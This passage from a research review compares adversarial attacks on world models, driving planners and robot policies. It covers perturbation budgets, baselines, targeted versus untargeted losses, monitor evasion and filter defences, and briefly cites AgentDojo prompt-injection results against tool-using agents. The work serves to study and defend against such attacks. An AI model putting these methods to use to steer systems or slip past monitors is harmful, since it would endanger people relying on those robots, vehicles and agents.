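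Comparing two attacks at a single perturbation budget is not enough, because both may have reached their limit at that budget. In DERAIL's tests on GTRS-Aug, the collision rate was 30.4% at ε = 2/255 and 50.6% at 8/255, then 54.4% at both 16/255 and 32/255. A comparison at the largest budget could therefore miss a big difference at the smallest.

Evaluations should compare the attack with random noise of the same size at every perturbation budget. Chen and colleagues first tested their attack on LaDi-WM only at ε = 0.06, and mistook the failures for general visual fragility until they tried smaller budgets.

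Other attacks need different harmless inputs for comparison. A patch should be compared with an ordinary picture of the same size in the same place, and a rendered false scene with a new rendering of the true scene. Bhosikar and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's planner succeeded in 85.3% of Push-T episodes with a re-rendered goal picture and 87.0% with the original, so re-rendering itself had little effect on that task.

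The damage from an attack can be compared with the damage from a perfect false input. Dividing the attack's drop in success by the drop from the perfect input gives 96% for Push-T at ε = 8/255 and 117% for Cube, even though the raw drops were 66 and 17 percentage points. The Cube result exceeds 100%, so the perfect input is a reference point rather than a strict maximum, although chance may explain the excess.

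Clean and attacked runs should use the same episodes and random seeds. Bhosikar and colleagues reproduced LeWorldModel's published success rate of 96% on the episodes from its original evaluation, but other sets of episodes gave 85% to 87%. Subtracting their success rate under attack from the published figure would have overstated the drop by about nine points. Pairing the runs this way also narrows the uncertainty. At ε = 4/255, the attack on the goal image lowered success by 54.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7 to 60.7.

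Results from small samples can be very misleading. A three-sample pilot by Chen and colleagues suggested that attacking a safety gate would nearly stop the robot from working, and that the gate detected corrupted futures perfectly. Their larger test of 179 samples supported neither conclusion. Even their main comparison on LaDi-WM leaves the size of the effect uncertain, with 95% intervals of 48% to 85% task success under noise and 1% to 24% under attack. A count of zero also needs an interval, because if none of 20 runs ends in a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

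If the victim has a defence, the attacker should know about it and optimise against it. Zhang and colleagues measure a defence by the share of lost performance it restores:

recovery = (R_defended − R_attacked) / (R_clean − R_attacked)

They then calculate the gap in recovery between an attacker who does not account for the defence and one who does. Suppose an agent scores 900 without an attack and 300 under attack. A filter that raises the score to 600 has a recovery of 0.5. If the score drops to 360 when the attacker optimises through the filter, recovery falls to 0.1 and the gap is 0.4.

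In tests, JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most performance against an unaware attacker but had larger gaps than adding Gaussian noise. The noise had a small gap mainly because it recovered little, and it sometimes made performance worse. A small gap is therefore a sign of a good defense only when recovery is high.

### A grid of attacks and outcomes

The most informative comparison would be a table that scores every attack on every measure, including those the attack did not optimise. The rows would include noise, a generic action loss, a representation-divergence attack, a targeted attack and, where possible, a perfect false input. Each cell would give a baseline-corrected result with its interval. The table would show whether a targeted attack causes its chosen event more often than a generic attack does, and how much less general damage it does.

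DERAIL's results come closest. The table below shows them for GTRS-Dense. The first column of figures shows the percentage drop in driving score, and the others show changes from the clean rate in percentage points.

| Attack | Driving score lost | Collision | Off-road | Wrong way | Too little time to avoid a collision | Uncomfortable motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD | 16.8% | +0.1 | +9.7 | +3.3 | +0.6 | +4.0 |
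| Encoder attack | 19.1% | −2.2 | +9.0 | +2.0 | −1.2 | +6.6 |
| DP-Attacker | 16.4% | −0.4 | +9.7 | +3.6 | +0.1 | +3.3 |
| DERAIL | 39.8% | +17.9 | +9.5 | +3.8 | +19.2 | +42.4 |

A reader who looked only at the off-road column might conclude that the choice of loss makes no difference, and one who looked only at the driving score would rank the encoder attack first among the three generic attacks. Adding up the columns would count some scenes more than once, because one plan can fail in several ways. The grid still lacks confidence intervals, a row for noise, and columns for displacement error and latent distance.

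ARB4WM has the best-matched attacks, but it reports only reward or task success. Bhosikar and colleagues measured one targeted attack by latent distance, decoded position, task success and directed failure, with the fullest set of controls. They have no planning result for the untargeted version, so the most important comparison, between the two versions' effects on planning, is missing. Schumann and colleagues used displacement error and predicted collisions to compare three losses for misleading a driving forecast, but reported real collision courses for only one. AgentDojo records the outcomes of both the user's task and the attacker's task for every episode, although most of its attacks pursue a specific goal.

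With this many metrics, almost any attack will rank first on one of them. Researchers should therefore state the attacker's goal, and the metric that measures it, before running the tests.

Even a complete grid would not show why an attack worked. Wang and colleagues warn that a collision or a low return alone does not show which component failed first. The world model may have predicted correctly while the planner used the wrong cost or the controller acted too late. They attribute a failure to the earliest stage where something relevant to safety was corrupted, and leave the cause unresolved if the evidence does not identify that stage.

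Finding the stage at which an attack takes effect requires an intervention. Dai and colleagues restored the clean imagined future while the attack continued, which removed 61% to 94% of the shift towards the attacker's chosen action across five world-action models. Their penalised attack kept the imagined future close to normal but still steered the robot, so a cause identified for one attack may not hold for another on the same model.

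## When the ranking of attacks changes

An invented example shows how the ranking of two attacks can change. A robot earns 10 for completing its task and 0 for stalling, and it loses c for a collision. The goal of attack U is any failure. It makes the robot stall in 88% of episodes and collide in 2%, and the robot completes its task in the other 10%. The goal of attack T is a collision, which it causes in 40% of episodes, and the robot completes its task in the other 60%.

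| Measure | Attack U | Attack T | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-failure rate | 90% | 40% | U |
| Collision rate | 2% | 40% | T |
| Mean return if c = 5 | 0.9 | 4 | U |
| Mean return if c = 50 | 0 | −14 | T |

The mean return is 1 − 0.02c under U and 6 − 0.4c under T. U therefore does more damage by return until c passes about 13.2, and T does more beyond that. If p is the success rate under each attack and q the collision rate, the crossover is at

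c* = 10 (p_T − p_U) / (q_T − q_U)

If T caused collisions in 60% of episodes instead of 40%, the crossover would fall to about 5.2.

The calculation treats both attacks as fixed. An attacker who trained a network to minimise return would adapt to c. At c = 50, a collision lowers the robot's return by 60 compared with a success, while a stall lowers it by only 10, so the network would learn to cause collisions where it could.

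*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the attacker's goal by a reward, g, which can be chosen to minimise the victim's return or to force a particular behaviour. In both cases, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the victim is part of the environment.

By definition, no attack with the same access and budget can do better on g than the optimal attack for g. If an attack optimised for g loses to such an attack on g, it must have fallen short of the optimum. Its surrogate loss may be a poor proxy for g, for example, or the optimiser may have stopped too soon.

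### Nine conditions

The order of two attacks can depend on any of the following.

- The outcome scored. On the driving planner GTRS-Dense, the encoder attack cost more driving score than untargeted PGD but caused fewer collisions.
- Whether the reward penalises the unsafe event. A collision sets the driving score to zero, so DERAIL led on score as well as on collisions. In the coin-collecting example, hitting the bomb costs the robot no more return than standing still.
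- How near and reachable the target is. PA-AD lowered returns more than SA-RL on three of four simulated robots, but it moved an object to a chosen distant spot in only 1% of attempts, compared with 75% for SA-RL.
- Whether the planner's choice depends on the disturbed part of the latent state. In the eight models that Dai and colleagues attacked, the largest component of the internal change had little effect on the action, so the attack with the largest latent distance need not be the most effective.
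- Whether feedback corrects the error. LingBot-VA still succeeded in 96.6% of episodes when its imagined future was corrupt, but an attack on its actions cut success on long tasks to 4%.
- Whether one attack has reached its limit. In the Atari game BeamRider, the deceptive-policy attack did less damage than the untargeted attack after one gradient step (a score of 308 against 189) and far more after ten (7 against 211).
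- When the attacker can act. On a robot lifting task, the targeted version of DP-Attacker caused more failures than the untargeted version if the attacker computed a new perturbation for every frame, but fewer if one perturbation had to serve for all frames.
- Whether the attack must transfer to an unseen model. UADA caused more failures than TMA on close relatives of the model used to build the patches, but slightly fewer on UniVLA (18% against 23%).
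- Whether the attack must avoid detection. Altering LeWorldModel's camera frames did almost as much damage as altering its goal picture, but the surprise monitor can catch only the attack on the camera frames.

The BeamRider and lifting results are the most direct reversals, because each compares a targeted and an untargeted attack on the same task. Each BeamRider average covers only five episodes, although the gap after ten steps is very large.

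The encoder attack on GTRS-Dense may resemble attack U. Bouzidi and colleagues use a driving score that multiplies two pass-or-fail checks, for collisions and staying on the road, by a weighted sum of progress, time to collision, comfort and driving direction. The encoder attack caused fewer violations than untargeted PGD of every kind except discomfort. Progress is the only component they do not list separately, so the attack probably made the car cover less ground. Overlap between violations could also contribute, because a plan that leaves the road and hits something loses its score only once.

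### Limits set by the target and the timing

A targeted attack can stop improving once it closely imitates its target. On Push-T, doubling the budget of Bhosikar and colleagues' attack on the goal picture from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered task success only from 21.3% to 19.0%, because the smaller budget already did nearly as much damage as a perfect image of the false goal. To do more damage, the attacker would have to choose a different target. A false goal with the block moved 35 pixels instead of 17 lowered task success to 7.7% at 8/255, the same as a perfect image of that goal.

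An untargeted loss has no target to limit it in this way, so an untargeted attack could be weaker than the targeted attack at small budgets but overtake it as the budget grows. The experiments on LeWorldModel don't rule this out.

In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the ranking of the generic losses changed with timing. The table shows damage scores for Dreamer-InfoNCE on four control tasks. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

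| Frames attacked | Random noise | Policy divergence | Policy entropy | Value suppression | Latent drift | Dynamics consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.872 | 0.438 | 0.385 | 0.399 | 0.464 | 0.513 |
| Second half | 0.926 | 0.755 | 0.791 | 0.703 | 0.772 | 0.803 |
| Every second | 0.913 | 0.711 | 0.670 | 0.616 | 0.698 | 0.773 |
| Every sixth | 0.954 | 0.926 | 0.905 | 0.934 | 0.933 | 0.942 |

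The policy entropy loss did the most damage when the attacker altered every frame, but it came fourth of five when the attacker altered only the second half of the episode. Value suppression did the most damage in the second-half test and came fourth when the attacker altered every sixth frame, though the differences at that spacing are small enough to be chance. The drop for policy entropy in the second-half test is larger, and policy entropy also came fourth on R2-Dreamer.

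### Attacks that must stay hidden or transfer

Dai and colleagues' penalised attack keeps the imagined future close to normal, but on FastWAM-Joint it steered the robot less than their standard attack. After one set of actions, the standard attack left the robot's hand an average of 27.4 cm from where it would have been without an attack, about twice as far as the penalised attack. The imagined future showed 61% of the real visual change under the standard attack and 14% under the penalised one.

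The standard attack is therefore stronger if nobody checks the imagined future, while the penalised attack has the advantage if a checker can stop the robot and the attacker wants it to keep moving. Both attacks left task success at 0% or 1%, so that measure can't be used to rank them. How much effect the attack loses by hiding also depends on the victim model. On Faster-WAM, the penalised attack kept at least 86% of the standard attack's effect on the action in every group of tasks. On LingBot-VA, it kept 80% in one group and only about a third in another.

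An attack that works very well on its original victim can also weaken when transferred to another model. Bouzidi and colleagues optimised a fixed DERAIL perturbation on GTRS-DP and applied it to GTRS-Dense. It lowered GTRS-Dense's driving score from 0.86 to 0.78, while a perturbation optimised on GTRS-Dense lowered it to 0.57. Transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners was close to zero.

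The DERAIL paper concludes that attacks transferred slightly better from GTRS-DP to GTRS-Dense than in the other direction. The driving score supports this, since it fell by 0.086 on GTRS-Dense and 0.067 on GTRS-DP. But collisions rose more on GTRS-DP, by 6.3 percentage points compared with 3.8 on GTRS-Dense. If the test used 79 scenes, as the percentages suggest, those increases amount to only five and three scenes, so neither ranking is reliable. The paper also did not test whether the generic attacks transfer, so it is unknown whether DERAIL would still beat them on an unseen planner.

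### Why a false goal was easier than a false future

Two results on steering latent states seem to conflict. On Push-T, Bhosikar and colleagues closed 97% of the distance to a false goal. When Chen and colleagues tried to make LingBot-VA predict a different scene, they closed only about 21% of the distance and concluded that precise steering is hard.

Part of the difference arises because Bhosikar and colleagues measured squared distance, while Chen and colleagues measured plain distance. An attack that closes a share s of the squared distance closes 1 − √(1 − s) of the plain distance. The table converts the published averages, so the converted values are approximate.

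| Victim and target | ε | Squared distance closed | Plain distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, block moved 17 pixels | 2/255 | 52% | 31% |
| LeWorldModel, block moved 17 pixels | 4/255 | 86% | 63% |
| LeWorldModel, block moved 17 pixels | 8/255 | 97% | 83% |
| LingBot-VA, different instruction | 0.1 to 0.4 | 71–77% | 46–52% |
| LingBot-VA, different scene | 0.2 | 37% | 21% |

On the same scale, the gap is still large, at 83% against 21%. The attack budget does not explain the gap, because an ε of 0.2 is at least about 26/255 on the usual pixel scales, which is larger than the budget for the attack on LeWorldModel.

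A more likely reason is that the false goal looked almost the same as the real one, with one object moved, while the other scene was a different kitchen. "Near" here means visually similar, since the false Push-T goals were about 16.7 units from the real ones in latent space, compared with a typical 19.7 units between unrelated scenes. A small change in the picture can move LeWorldModel's encoding a long way, which helps the attacker.

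The shape of the latent space may explain why larger displacements are harder to imitate. Bhosikar and colleagues compared the direction the encoding moved with the direction predicted from a tiny movement of the block. The cosine similarity was 0.90 or higher for movements of 2 to 4 pixels, but fell to 0.65 at 16 pixels and 0.28 at 32. The route to a distant target therefore curves, and the initial direction soon stops pointing towards it. This fits the attack's weaker imitation of the 35-pixel shift at 4/255.

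Distance to the target cannot be the whole explanation. On LeWorldModel, the separate position-reading network placed the block nearer the 35-pixel target in 24% of scenes at 4/255 and 90% at 8/255. On LingBot-VA, a fourfold increase in perturbation size barely helped, even when the scene stayed the same and only the instruction differed. The attacker on LeWorldModel changes the encoder's output directly, and a real image close to the original produces the target encoding. On LingBot-VA, the perturbation has to work through a generator that continues the current frame. When the target is a different instruction, the attacker also has to use pixels to imitate the effect of words, and there may be no slightly altered image that does this.

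The experiments also required different amounts of control, because a modest shift in the encoding can make a planner miss its goal but cannot turn one scene into another.

Their limit on steering applies to imagined scenes but not to actions. Dai and colleagues measured how far one action component moved towards the attacker's target, as a percentage of half that component's range. At 4/255, the shift was 18% to 20% on LingBot-VA and 56% to 91% on three other models. Random noise and BadWAM, which has no target direction, moved it by at most 1.6%.

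This agrees with Chen and colleagues' argument that an attack is easier when more internal states count as success. Dai and colleagues' target is a single number, and their standard attack lets the other action components and the imagined future change freely. Far more internal states can produce that number than correspond to one particular future in a particular kitchen.

Several parts of this explanation are untested. Attacking LingBot-VA with a target future from the same scene, but with one object moved, would show whether nearby scenes are easier to imitate for that model too. Attacking LeWorldModel with an unrelated scene as the target would help separate the effects of latent distance and pixel distance, because the target would be only slightly farther away in latent space but very different in pixels. It is also unclear why LingBot-VA's actions were harder to steer than those of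 the other models, and whether the same property limited the steering of its imagined scenes.

### When victims change places

The ranking of attacks on one victim can change without changing the ranking of victims under one attack, and vice versa. In Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, DERAIL did the most damage to each of the four driving planners, by both score and collisions, but the ranking of the planners depended on the attack. The table shows the percentage of the driving score that each planner lost.

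| Planner | Untargeted PGD | Encoder attack | DP-Attacker | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 15.9 | −0.1 | 34.2 | 60.0 |
| GTRS-DP | 46.0 | 20.4 | 24.3 | 80.1 |
| GTRS-Aug | 45.0 | 23.1 | 44.7 | 72.9 |
| GTRS-Dense | 16.8 | 19.1 | 16.4 | 39.8 |

A developer who tested only untargeted PGD and the encoder attack would choose DiffusionDrive as the most robust planner. But under DERAIL, DiffusionDrive lost 20 percentage points more than GTRS-Dense. GTRS-DP and GTRS-Aug also swapped ranks between DP-Attacker and DERAIL. GTRS-Dense, however, did best on collisions under every attack, with the smallest increase or the largest decrease.

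The attacker's camera access changed which planners were hurt most, even when the attack loss stayed the same. With DERAIL on the front camera, DiffusionDrive lost less of its score than GTRS-DP or GTRS-Aug. On the left camera, DiffusionDrive lost 51% of its score, while the other three planners lost between 12% and 19%. DiffusionDrive seems to rely much more on its side cameras than the other planners do.

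The perturbation budget also changed which of LeWorldModel's tasks looked most vulnerable. At 2/255, Bhosikar and colleagues' attack on the goal picture lowered success by 25 percentage points on Push-T, 42 on Two-Room and 31 on Reacher. At 4/255, Push-T had the largest drop, at 55 points, compared with 48 on Two-Room and 32 on Reacher. Push-T looked more robust at the smaller budget because its false goal was harder to imitate. At that budget, the attack closed only 52% of the squared distance to the false goal on Push-T, compared with 86% on Two-Room and 79% on Reacher.

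Few studies rank the same victim models under both a targeted and an untargeted attack. Dai and colleagues nearly do this on RoboTwin, a benchmark of 50 simulated robot tasks. Their standard attack cut every model's success rate to between 0% and 2%, too narrow a range to rank the models by failure rate. The models differed more in how far they shifted towards the attacker's chosen action, from 29% for FastWAM-Joint to 85% for one version of OpenWAM.

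FastWAM had the largest drop in success under the untargeted BadWAM attack, from 92.0% to 84.0%, yet it was one of the models that the targeted attack steered least, with a shift of 29.5%. However, random noise alone lowered FastWAM's success to 86.5%, so BadWAM added only 2.5 points to the loss, and on some other models it did less harm than noise. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the models would rank under a strong untargeted attack.

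The four versions of OpenWAM differ only in which parts of the model can attend to one another. Steering was weaker in the two versions whose actions can use the imagined future, which shifted by 51% and 63%, than in the two whose actions cannot, which shifted by 77% and 85%. This pattern did not hold for FastWAM and FastWAM-Joint, which shifted by almost the same amount although only FastWAM-Joint uses the imagined future to act.

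Tool-using language agents provide a clearer example of a reversal. In AgentDojo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap ranks depending on whether the attacker's task or the user's task is scored. But in all of those attacks the attacker wants the agent to perform a specific task, so the scores do not show how the models would rank against text designed only to disrupt them.

### When defences change places

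Bouzidi and colleagues applied three simple filters to front-camera images that DERAIL had perturbed. The table shows the percentage of its driving score that each planner still lost.

| Planner | No filter | Colour changes | Smoothing | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 57.8 | 45.9 | 33.0 | 41.2 |
| GTRS-DP | 73.8 | 71.2 | 72.7 | 65.4 |
| GTRS-Aug | 65.1 | 60.3 | 62.8 | 61.4 |
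| GTRS-Dense | 46.6 | 47.5 | 46.0 | 50.9 |

Each filter ranked first on at least one planner, although only DiffusionDrive recovered much of its score. The results also depend on which outcome is scored. On GTRS-DP, added noise cut off-road driving from 51.7% to 39.8% but collisions only from 54.1% to 53.3%. On GTRS-Dense, the same filter raised collisions from 37.3% to 41.2%.

A filter's value also depends on what the agent needs to see. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, filters recovered the most performance on sliding a plate and the least on balancing a pole on a cart. They suggest that filtering leaves the plate and its goal recognisable but blurs the thin pole that the agent has to track.

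These filter tests did not compare a targeted attack with an untargeted one. Adversarial training provides some evidence for comparing attacks with different objectives, but in Bai and colleagues' tests, the ranking of RAT and SA-RL as training opponents reversed between the door and faucet tasks.

In AgentDojo, the ranking of defences changed more clearly depending on what was measured. Repeating the user's request was the best way to preserve the user's task, while restricting the available tools was the best way to block the attacker's task.
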